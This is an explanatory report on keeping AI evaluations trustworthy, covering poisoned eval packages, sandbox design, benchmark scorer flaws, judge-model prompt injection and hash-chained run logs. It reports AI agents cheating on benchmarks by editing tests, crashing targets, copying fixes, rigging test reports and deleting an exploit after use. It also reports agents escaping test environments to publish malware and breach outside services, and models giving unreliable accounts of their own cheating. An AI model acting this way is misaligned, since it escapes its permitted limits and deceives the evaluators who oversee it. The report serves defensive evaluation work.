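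Attackers can exploit a harness through the untrusted material it handles, such as the model's output. In June 2025, the security company Aikido published *promptflow-evals is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)*, which describes a flaw in a Python package used to evaluate language-model applications. When versions 0.3.0 to 0.3.4 read a record of a model's tool calls, they could execute part of the text as code. Specially written messages could also add unauthorised roles to the chat history. Version 0.3.5 fixed both problems, and Aikido does not report that anyone exploited them.

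On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM is a package that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface. Its *Security Update* (2026) says that these versions searched computers for secrets, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the settings where programs often keep API keys, and sent what they found to the attackers. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing releases. A tester could have been exposed without choosing to install LiteLLM, because other packages, including some agent frameworks, install it automatically.

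The two organisations disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day, so a tester checking old logs should use this longer window.

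PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its dependency list specified exact versions. Neither organisation reports any change to an evaluation score, and the malware's purpose was theft. The risk to recorded results is that an attacker could later use a stolen key to get into the tester's logs or cloud account.

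Evaluations can endanger the software supply chain too. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It was available for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

### Fixing and checking the environment

Some of these problems persist because records describe the environment too loosely. The table gives common entries and more informative alternatives.

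| Part of E | Common entry | More informative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Network | "Offline" | Permitted connections at each stage, with the results of a test from inside the container |
| Resources | "4 GB of memory" | Guaranteed amount, shutdown limit, time limit and number of attempts cut off |
| Image | Name and tag | Digest of the finished image |
| Packages | Names and version numbers | Dependency list with a digest for every file |
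| Leftover state | "Fresh container" | Every cache or service that attempts share |

The image digest should cover the finished image, with all software installed. If the setup script downloads packages each time a container starts, two containers started from the same image can end up with different software. The digest also records only which image the tester named, so proving that this image ran requires attestation.

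PyPI recommends using a lock file, which lists the version of every package and a digest for every package archive. The installer can then reject a file that doesn't match its digest. PyPI warns that the popular command "pip freeze" does not produce a lock file, because it records only names and versions.

Exact versions also preserve old flaws. The scan of Harbor produced ten critical findings, all in bundled third-party benchmarks and mostly in their fixed dependency lists. Whether they matter depends on how well the containers are isolated. The tester has to choose between keeping a known flaw and updating the package, which may change the scores and make them less comparable. One compromise is to wait a few days before installing new versions, except for urgent security fixes, so that researchers have time to find malware. PyPI recommends such a delay and gives three days as an example.

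Test environments should block every network connection that the tester hasn't explicitly allowed, a policy called default-deny. After its incidents, Anthropic asked outside organisations to use sealed environments, connected only to the model's API, when testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They must verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

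Anthropic also wants its partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If someone then misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies and the prompt contains no false statement about E.

Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a solution. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Agents that can't succeed within the rules seem more likely to look for a way around them.

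Keys need similar care. Anthropic asks its partners to keep API keys outside the environment so the agent can't read them. PyPI advises package publishers to replace long-lived tokens with ones that expire quickly, so a thief has little time to use them. Testers could similarly create a key with a spending limit for each run and cancel it afterwards.

Starting a fresh environment for each scenario prevents most accidental leftovers, but it takes time and can mean downloading the same packages for thousands of containers. Shared caches reduce these repeated downloads. A cache is safer if agents can only read it and nobody updates it during the run. The scorer also needs to be separate from anything the agent can alter.

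Checks made beforehand can miss an unknown weakness, so both companies have added monitoring. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment as its single layer of protection. It now uses an automated classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of its more capable models. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI tested the system on that incident after using what it had learned from it to improve the monitor, so a new kind of escape might be harder to catch.

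Stopping a task also affects the score, so the tester should specify in advance, in the rule for errors, whether a stopped attempt counts as a failure and what happens if the alert turns out to be false.

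## Can the tested system or the scorer falsify the score?

Even in a sealed environment without internet access, an agent can reach the scorer through its output, which the scorer has to read. If the agent can influence what the scorer reads in a way the tester didn't foresee, it can pass without doing the task. A scorer can also be wrong without any interference from the agent, especially when the scorer is a language model.

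### What counts as cheating and how common it is

Hamin and Edelman, who work on evaluations at CAISI, define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". The definition does not depend on whether the prompt stated a rule or the model understood it. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement. An agent that looks up a published fix has therefore cheated even if nobody told it not to.

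CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI review tool, and people then checked each success the tool had flagged as cheating. Because the tool may have missed some cases, the rates are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of attempts that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
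| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

Individual models differ from these averages. CAISI names five models that attempted each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. OpenAI's o4-mini produced all five submissions that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, which is 1% of its attempts.

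The rate for CVE-Bench is high partly because several models found the same loopholes in its 15 tasks. In one task, the agent was supposed to exploit a specific flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was down.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model guessed at the answer to at least one Cybench task, and every guess was wrong. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the harness restores those files before scoring.

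AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts both attempted and successful cheating, which it limits to actions that are outside a task's scope or against the rules. Every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. That rate includes failed attempts, which may be most of them, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published results and knows of no case in which cheating inflated those results.

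It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more often. Only cheating could succeed on those tasks, so the result may partly reflect skill at finding loopholes. One of AISI's own tasks was impossible by accident, and a model working on it tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside service. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

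### A scorer that relies on what the agent can change

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* why restoring the test files does not fully protect SWE-bench. The harness applies the agent's changes to the project in a container, restores a list of test files, runs the tests there and reads the results they report. It leaves any other files that the agent added. The test runner automatically loads a certain kind of settings file, which can change the reported results. Nine lines of code are enough to make almost every task count as solved.

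Suppose M solves 350 of its 500 tasks properly and adds such a file to the other 150 submissions. The record shows 500 passes. The scorer's digest matches the expected one because nobody changed the scorer, and all the restored test files are genuine. Re-scoring the saved submissions gives 100% again because each of the 150 still contains the file. Most checks on the record would therefore support a score of 100%, when the correct score is 70%.

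The central fault is that the scorer relies on something the tested system can influence. Some reliance is unavoidable, so the tester has to separate the work the system submits from the verdict on it. In SWE-bench, the system should control the repaired code but not the report of whether the tests passed.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking, which means maximising a score without doing the intended task. They sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. The table lists the boundary that fails in each class and an example from a benchmark they examined.

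| Flaw | Boundary that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Between the agent's files and the scorer's workspace | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests alongside files the agent added |
| Answers shipped with the test | Between the stored answers and the agent | NetArena's public code repository includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution in the evaluator | Between submitted text and the scorer's own program | One part of AgentBench can execute a submitted answer as code |
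| Injection into a judging model | Between the answer and the judge's instructions | WebArena inserts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts and ends |
| Weak string matching | Between a correct answer and text that merely contains one | WebArena can accept a long list that happens to include the right answer |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | Between a failed check and a valid result | A submission that crashes MLE-bench's scoring function can escape being recorded as a failure |
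| Trusting untrusted output | Between the agent's files and the official score | FrontierSWE reads the score from a folder the agent can write to |
| Excessive permissions | Between the container and the computer that hosts it | An AgentBench container has administrator rights and access to the host's container controls |

Weak string matching and logic gaps fit the idea of a trust boundary less well than the others, because they are mistakes in the scoring rule. An agent could benefit from them by accident, for instance by giving a rambling answer that mentions several possibilities.

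The classes also overlap. Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified to illustrate isolation failure, but in their list of each benchmark's major flaws they classify it under trusting untrusted output. Both labels fit because the agent's file enters the scorer's workspace and the scorer then accepts the altered results.

Excessive permissions rarely falsify a score on their own, but they can make another flaw more damaging. For example, if an agent can get the scorer to execute text the agent wrote, AgentBench's permissions could let it take over the host computer, including any other runs or logs stored there.

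### An automated audit of ten benchmarks

Checking a benchmark for all eight classes by hand takes time and must be repeated for each new version. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark before anyone uses it to test models. In their experiments, the agent was Claude Code running in a container.

BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code, lists its tasks and maps the points where the tested agent's output enters the scorer. It then looks for each class of flaw, using both conventional code-scanning tools and a coding agent's reading of the code. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official scoring process and keeps improving it so that it works on more tasks. This last stage checks the earlier findings by showing whether the exploit produces a high score.

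The ten benchmarks had between 17 and 5,030 tasks each and covered programming, web browsing, desktop software and other work. BenchJack produced a working exploit for every one. On nine, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exception, AgentBench, contains several kinds of task, and the exploit got credit for every task in its database section. In six of the ten benchmarks, the major flaw was poor isolation, trust in output the agent could alter, or both.

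BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected a single task or the whole benchmark. This count is less certain than the scores because an exploit confirms only the flaws it uses. Many of the flaws would hardly change a benchmark's total score, but a flaw shared by every task can make that score meaningless.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to basic design choices that a small correction can't undo, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

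They continued with the four benchmarks that had responded best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, but a different attacker still might, particularly because the attacking and repairing agents were both versions of Claude Code and could miss the same flaws.

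These results show what an agent could do, not that any published score came from such an exploit. CAISI's low rates suggest that models seldom succeeded this way in its 2025 transcripts. Wang and colleagues, however, cite METR's observation that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hacked in over 30% of evaluation runs. The frequency seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the model, so a low rate for one model doesn't show that a flawed scorer is safe to use with another.

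### A model's exploit and a submitter's doctored agent

Wang and colleagues restrict BenchJack's exploits to what a model could do in a legitimate run, because almost any benchmark is easy to beat if the person running it can alter the software. An exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during the test. They classify patching the agent beforehand, for example by building the answers into its scaffold, as cheating by the submitter rather than a flaw in the benchmark.

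One WebArena exploit only loosely fits this restriction. WebArena sends requests for the tested model and the judging model to the same address, so BenchJack's stand-in for the tested model can also reply as the judge. A model in an ordinary run couldn't do this, although a company serving both models could. WebArena also has leaked answers and weak string matching, so BenchJack's near-perfect score on it may not depend on this exploit.

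Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* makes a similar distinction. An attempt scores 0 if the model exploits a loophole, but the whole submission is removed if the submitter cheated. Both happen in practice. DebugML's *agentic safety testing* describes how Meerkat, a tool for searching large collections of transcripts, found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

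CAISI uses "cheating" for a model's behaviour, while Wang and colleagues and Terminal-Bench use it only for what people do. A benchmark maker can prevent a model's exploit by repairing the scorer, but that does little to stop a submitter who controls the agent and the computer it runs on. Guarding against such a submitter calls for evidence about the run itself.

### IQuest-Coder and the repository history

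The open coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 was released with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but it had benefited from the loophole that Jain closed by removing each project's history. According to Wang and colleagues, it copied fixes from the history for roughly a quarter of its correct answers. The developer had used outdated container images that still exposed later changes, according to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review on the technical blog aicybr. The developer reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

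On 500 tasks, the original score corresponds to 407 successes, of which about 100 were copied. The corrected score of 76.2%, which the developer itself reported, corresponds to 381 successes, only 26 fewer. The model could apparently solve most of the copied tasks by itself, much as Jain found with Claude Opus 4.8. The share of copied answers is therefore a poor estimate of how much a score is inflated, and the tester has to close the loophole and run the test again.

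An old image and an agent that searched for the easiest route were enough to give a false impression of the model's ability, without any dishonesty by the developer. CAISI looked for the same behaviour in its own transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes, but never the fix for the bug it was working on.

Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the original bug report when it starts each container, and blocks network access so that the agent can't find the fix elsewhere. Deleting the history at startup also protects a tester who unknowingly has an old image.

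### Protecting the evaluation script

In some tests, an agent must train a machine-learning model and can edit the script that measures the result. *RewardHackingAgents* compared defences in this setting on three small tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether text is positive or negative. It measured two ways to falsify the result: tampering with the evaluation script, and leakage, in which the agent's training code reads test data it should not see.

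The experiment compared four sets of rules. The first let the agent read and edit everything. The second locked the evaluator. The harness used a hash to record any change to the evaluator's script, then computed the official score with an untouched copy stored outside the agent's files. The third blocked access to test data during training, and the fourth combined the protections of the second and third.

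A scripted attacker made 120 attempts under each set of rules with each of two language models. With no protection, it succeeded every time at both tampering and leakage. Locking the evaluator stopped all the tampering but none of the leakage, while blocking access to the test data did the reverse. Only the combination stopped both. The outside copy kept the score correct, since the hash alone would only have revealed the tampering.

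Agents told only to improve their results tampered with the evaluation in half of their runs, and none tried to read the test data. This rate is hard to generalise because the language models were small and old (TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5), and any edit to the main evaluation script counted as a tampering attempt, whatever its purpose. The runs were also split equally between two agent designs, so a rate of exactly half could mean that one design edited the script every time and the other never did.

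Locking the evaluator made these agents' runs about 25% to 31% longer. When an agent changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%. The access logs could also miss files read by a separate program that the agent had started.

### When a language model is the scorer

A judging model adds problems that an ordinary script does not have. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a judge as a function of its weights, the answers it is judging and the surrounding context. In the notation used here:

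> g(x) = J_θ(x, c)

The tested system controls its answer, which reaches the judge model as one piece of text with the rest of the prompt, such as the marking guide and any worked examples. An answer can therefore include an instruction to mark it correct, and the judge may follow it. One attack covered in the review makes a judge prefer whichever response the attacker has chosen.

Injection into a judge is less reliable than exploiting a scoring script, because its success depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues rated it among the less severe classes of flaw they found, and it was not the major flaw in any of the ten benchmarks. One successful injection can still determine the score for a whole task when that score depends on a single judge's answer to a single question.

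A run record also needs to identify the formula's θ and c, because the same answer may receive a different verdict if either changes. Suppose a judge passes 350 of M's 500 saved answers in June. The provider then updates the judging model without changing its name, and in July it passes 335 of the same answers. M's score has dropped from 70% to 67% although M has not changed. If the log gives only the judge's name, a reader can't tell this from a decline in M. When a judge compares two answers, their order can also affect the verdict, so the record should include it too.

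As a precaution, evaluators can have the judge grade a fixed set of answers, already marked by people, before every run. A shift in its verdicts would show that the judge had changed. Saving the judge's full prompts and replies would help later readers identify the cause.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the choice of scorer matters. They used Garak, a program that sends a model hostile prompts and reports the share that produce the unwanted behaviour, called the attack success rate. Garak's scorers are mostly simple rules, such as a search for phrases that indicate a refusal. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models across 25 categories of attack, then scored them with both Garak's scorers and a Grok 4.1 judge.

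For N responses, the disagreement rate between scorers g₁ and g₂ is:

> D = (number of responses where g₁ and g₂ give different verdicts) / N

D was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in the "Misleading" category.

To find out which scorer was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, grade the responses in those 22 categories. Garak's scorers agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of the responses, and Grok agreed with it on 89%. For "Misleading", Garak's rule agreed with GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time, so reversing the rule's verdicts would have greatly increased agreement. But Garak's rules did better than Grok in four categories. A majority vote among three judging models did slightly worse than Grok alone. GPT-5.2 is also an imperfect reference. It agreed with a human grader, the paper's first author, on 93% of a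 sample of 200 responses.

Erez and colleagues report that attack success rates "can vary by up to ±33%" depending on the evaluator. The figure is one minus the agreement between Grok and GPT-5.2 in a given category, so it is the most the two rates could differ, not a measured change in the published rate. For example, if two judges disagree on 33 of 100 responses, their rates differ by 33 points when the first judge labels all 33 successful and the second labels none of them successful. If the first labels 17 of them successful and the second labels the other 16 successful, the rates differ by only one point.

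### Building a scorer that is harder to fool

The most useful protection is to run the scorer on a separate machine that the agent has never touched. The tester copies the agent's finished work to that machine and brings in the tests and answers from a protected source. Wang and colleagues put this first in a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark makers. They recommend making the scoring files read-only for the agent if it has to share a machine with the scorer.

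A separate machine does not fully solve the problem for coding tasks, because the tests still have to run the agent's code. If the code and the tests run in the same process, the code may be able to alter the reported results there too. A safer design runs the submitted program separately from the tests, sends it inputs and checks its outputs. This is easy for a program that reads a file and prints an answer, but harder for a library that tests normally load directly.

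The scorer should also treat everything it receives from the agent as data and never execute it as code. If the answer should be a list of numbers, the scorer should reject anything else. If the scorer is a model, the tester can mark where the answer begins and ends, remove text that looks like instructions, and require a verdict in a fixed format. These steps reduce the risk of manipulation but don't eliminate it, because the model still has to read the answer. Comparing its verdicts with the results of a simple rule can catch some of the remaining errors.

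Hidden tests help against code written only to pass the visible ones. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests tests that use values the agent has not seen. For example, if the visible tests call an addition function with 2 and 3, a hidden test can call it with 14 and 9. But outsiders can't inspect a hidden test for mistakes, and a faulty one may reject a correct solution.

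CAISI also rewrote its CVE-Bench prompt. It had told models to use only the information provided, although it considered it reasonable for them to download the target's source code. CAISI now permits this and tells models that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. An unenforced rule can make a comparison less fair, because models that follow it score lower than those that ignore it. CAISI therefore suggests adding a judge to look for violations where they are common, though this adds another fallible scorer.

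Benchmark makers can attack their own benchmark before releasing it. The simplest test in the checklist is to submit an empty answer to every task, since a scorer that awards points for an empty answer is faulty. BenchJack automates more elaborate attacks. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell by up to 10% after a loophole affecting three CVE-Bench tasks was closed.

Testing with correct solutions is just as necessary, because a benchmark can also score a model too low, and a search for undeserved passes would miss such errors. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, although the ranking stayed much the same.

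### The limits of catching it afterwards

An evaluator who discovers a loophole after a run can search the transcripts and rescore the affected attempts. This worked for the SWE-bench history loophole because the benchmark's maintainers had published the logs of leaderboard entries, so other people could check them. The evaluator needs complete transcripts and must know what to look for. The evaluator also needs a rule for counting the affected attempts, and the choice of rule made a very large difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

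Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked about it, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some may have believed the action was allowed. The models' written reasoning was not much more reliable as evidence. It often didn't mention the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action itself. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

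AISI mainly used a language model to read each whole transcript, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. DebugML points out that a monitor that reads transcripts one at a time can also miss patterns visible only across many of them. For example, an agent whose scaffold contains the answers might look merely competent on any single task, but it would look much more suspicious after submitting the official solution word for word on 200 tasks in a row.

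Agents may also remove the evidence. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted an exploit after using it. A reviewer who examined only the final files would not find the exploit, but a transcript stored outside the environment would still contain the commands. Like a judging model, the monitor reads text written by the agent, so an instruction hidden in the transcript could influence its verdict.

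## Run records and how tampering with them is detected

A transcript stored outside the agent's reach can show how a score came about, but only if it contains the right details and nobody has changed it since the run. Cryptography can help detect later changes, but it can't recover details the harness never saved.

### What a run record must hold

Recording a setting is often not enough to explain a result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the maximum length of its answers. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, but 59.2% of its answers hit the limit. If the record gives the limit without the number of truncated answers, a reader can't tell how many failures the limit caused.

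In another experiment, Verma scored one fixed set of answers with three rules for finding the final number in the text. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The record therefore needs the score, the raw output, the extracted answer and the version of the extraction rule.

For each term of the formula, the table separates what the harness can capture from what a person has to enter.

| Term | Captured by the harness | Entered by a person |
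|---|---|---|
| Model M | Name requested, name the API returned, time of each call; digest of the weights if the tester has them | Any assurance from the provider about which version it served |
| Configuration C | Full prompts, scaffold version, tools, sampling settings, limits, number of attempts cut off | Reasons for choosing the settings |
| Environment E | Image and package digests, connection tests, memory limits, crashes | Who reviewed the isolation, and when |
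| Scenario set S | Identifier and digest of every task; which tasks started and finished | Reasons for excluding a task |
| Scorer g | Scorer digest, judge's version and prompts, raw output, extracted answer, verdict | Manual corrections and the reasons for them |
| Aggregation A and figure R | Digest of the totalling code, number of attempts, calculated result | The rule for errors and the figure sent for publication |

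Captured fields avoid typing mistakes and lapses of memory, but some only repeat what the provider reports. For example, the harness records the model name it requested directly, but copies the returned name from the provider's response. A good record would label such copied fields so that readers don't mistake them for independent evidence.

Some of the right-hand column can't be automated, because a program can't determine why a tester left out a task. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose storing human decisions in the same log as the machine's entries, but as separate types of event. An approval or a waiver includes the name of the person responsible, the reason and the scope of the decision. If someone excludes a task after seeing its score, the exclusion will appear after the score in the log, provided that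 the person enters the decision when making it.

A record for the 500-task run might begin like this, with invented values and shortened digests:

```
run: coding-0914        started: 2026-09-14 09:02 UTC

CAPTURED BY THE HARNESS
M  requested: m-2026-08-01    returned by API: m-2026-08-01
C  scaffold: 3f9c1e...   prompts: 81d0b7...   temperature: 0.7
   attempts per task: 1   token limit: 200000   cut off: 6
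E  image: c47a20...   packages: 5be913...   outside network: blocked
S  manifest: 90e4d8...   listed: 500   started: 500   scored: 500
g  scorer: 1a77f2...   judging model: none
A  code: e65b3c...   passed: 350   result: 70.0%

ENTERED BY A PERSON
settings approved by: evaluation lead, 2026-09-13
excluded tasks: none      score corrections: none

TASK ENTRY 217
input: 7c02aa...   output: d918f4...   tests: 11 passed, 1 failed
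score: 0   previous entry: 4e6d55...   this entry: b3907c...
```

The harness would save the prompts, outputs and code themselves alongside this summary, since a checker can't use a digest without the file. A digest can also hide a simple mistake. In Verma's sample record, which has illustrative values, the digest of the chat template begins with e3b0c44298fc, as does the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. A real harness that failed to load its template could store the same value, and the field would look properly filled in.

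Verma recommends creating the record before the model starts and adding the digests of the outputs at the end, because someone who reconstructs it later may miss the setting that changed the score. An automatic check should reject the record if a required field is missing, if a digest doesn't lead to a file, or if a version is only a movable label such as "main". Such a check can't detect a value that makes no sense. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that the checking program that comes with their 2026 study, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, would accept a temperature of 999.

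### Changing one score from fail to pass

Suppose the record above is correct, and an employee later changes the score in entry 217 from 0 to 1. The employee also changes the line about the tests, raises the number of passes to 351 and updates the result to 70.2%. The altered log is consistent, so adding up the scores would not reveal the change.

If a tester publishes a digest of the original run log and an employee later alters the log, the altered file's digest won't match the published one. The mismatch shows that the log changed, but not which entry. This check fails if the employee can also replace the published digest.

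A hash chain protects the order of the entries as well as their content. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

> hᵢ = H( eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁ )

H is the hash function, eᵢ is the i-th entry, and ‖ means joining data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so a small open-source library by Ojewale and colleagues uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. To check the log, the library recalculates the hashes from the beginning and reports the first mismatch. If the employee edits only entry 217 and the totals, the check stops at entry 217.

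But the employee can also recalculate the hashes of entries 217 to 500. Any laptop can do these 284 short calculations in well under a second, and the new chain has no broken links. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who holds the log can build a new chain as easily as the harness built the old one. Politis and Pappas (2026) therefore warn in *LLM-Attack Suite*, a framework for testing attacks on private text, that an unsigned chain "does not authenticate an untrusted producer". The framework's chained records reveal edits only to someone who has kept the earlier hashes.

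Ojewale and colleagues claim that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Replaying can confirm this only if the auditor also has a separately stored copy of the final hash. Without that copy, for instance, the auditor could miss the deletion of the last 20 entries, because the shorter chain is still valid. If all 20 were failures, the score would rise to 350/480, or 72.9%. Comparing the log with the task manifest would expose this deletion. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and outside timestamps for stronger protection, but their basic chain has neither.

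Signing the final hash stops anyone who lacks the private key from passing off a new chain as the tester's. An employee with access to the key can still sign an altered log. A reader who saw only the altered log would not detect the change, but one who had also kept the original could show that the organisation had signed two conflicting logs, which would be hard for it to explain.

A log with a valid signature can still be false. If the employee changes entry 217 before anyone signs the log, the only signed version contains the false entry.

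### Merkle trees and outside logs

Checking a chain from its start requires every entry, which is awkward if the entries contain secret questions. A Merkle tree allows someone to check one entry without seeing the others. It is a structure that combines many digests into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single digest, the root, remains. For four entries with digests h₁ to h₄:

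> root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the tester reveals that entry, the digest h₄ and the combined digest H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The reader calculates h₃ from the entry, combines it with the other two values and compares the result with the published root. With 500 entries, the proof needs at most nine extra digests, because nine rounds of pairing reduce 500 digests to one.

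Changing the score of task 217 changes its digest and every combined digest above it, including the root. Someone who holds both versions of the tree can find the altered task by following the differing digests down from the root. But the tree is no harder to rebuild than a chain. The employee can quickly calculate a new root, so readers can detect the change only if they got the old root from somewhere the employee can't reach.

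A transparency log, a public list to which an outside organisation only ever adds entries, provides such a place. The tester submits the root to the log when the run ends. The organisation typically stores the list in its own Merkle tree and signs that tree's root, so it can prove that an entry is included and that today's list still contains yesterday's unchanged. Web browsers already rely on a system with this design, Certificate Transparency, to help expose certificates issued without the website owner's knowledge.

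The employee could also submit the altered root, but readers would then see two entries for the same run. Removing the original entry would require the operator's help, and people who had saved the operator's earlier signed roots could detect the removal. A dishonest operator might instead show different lists to different people, so they need to compare the roots they receive.

| Layer | What exposes the change to task 217 | When the change goes unnoticed |
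|---|---|---|
| Digest of the log | The altered file has a different digest | The employee replaces the published digest too |
| Hash chain | Entry 217 no longer matches its stored hash | The employee recalculates the chain and no reader has the old final hash |
| Signature | The old signature doesn't fit the new log | The employee can use the key and no reader has the old version |
| Merkle tree | The root changes | The employee rebuilds the tree and no reader has the old root |
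| Transparency log | The new root differs from the one submitted after the run | The employee made the change before the tester submitted the root |

None of these layers protects the period before the first hash leaves the tester's control. The harness can shorten this period by submitting a hash after each task instead of waiting until the end of the run. A dishonest tester could still run a modified harness that invents results from the start, a problem hardware-signed records are meant to address.

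Processing time is a weak reason for leaving out these protections. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs each request a model makes to an outside tool and adds it to a Merkle-based log. Verifying a request took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, so checking 500 task entries at that rate would take less than five seconds. The system also puts every record into a standard form before hashing it, so that a different order of fields or an extra space doesn't look like tampering. But the paper excludes insiders from its threat model, so the scheme as described offers little assurance against the employee in this example.

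An append-only log still allows honest corrections, because the tester can add the corrected score as a new entry and leave the original in place.

### An untouched record that contradicted its description

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own software and found that they had described it incorrectly, though they report no tampering with the records. Their paper, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), examines CASCADE, a filter that looks for prompt injection, or text written to make a model ignore its proper instructions. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. They evaluated a fixed version of the code on 5,000 texts, identified by a digest, and saved CASCADE's decision on every text.

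One evaluation compared a set of rules on its own with a pipeline that was supposed to add further stages to those rules. The pipeline detected 94.77% of the malicious texts, compared with 61.05% for the rules alone, but the improvement can't be credited to the added stages alone because the test script had loaded two different rule engines from two different files. The difference was visible in the records, which included the output of the pipeline's own rule stage. That stage had flagged 3,707 texts, while the separately tested rules had flagged only 2,216 of the same texts.

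The rule for blocking a text was wrong too. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person, and according to its documentation it blocks a text when a combined score reaches a threshold. In the run without an optional language-model reviewer, the pipeline blocked 51 texts. The threshold accounted for 24 of them, all within the first 48 texts of the run. The threshold blocked nothing after that, because a calibration component had used different thresholds during a warm-up period. Duplicates in the test set revealed the change, as CASCADE blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but only referred them to a person when they came up again.

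The other 27 blocks came from a component meant to inspect tool responses. The test contained none, so the pipeline gave the component the first 100 characters of each input, and it reacted to words such as "password". Of the 27 texts it blocked, 23 were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. According to the documentation published with the data, this component had flagged nothing.

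The threshold for referring a text to a person was uncertain. The code contained four candidate values and the deployment files selected 0.42, but the saved scores suggested it was 0.36. CASCADE moves certain scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold, and 158 saved scores were exactly 0.31 and 88 were exactly 0.34. The researchers couldn't infer the blocking threshold this way because CASCADE had not saved the combined score it uses to decide whether to block a text.

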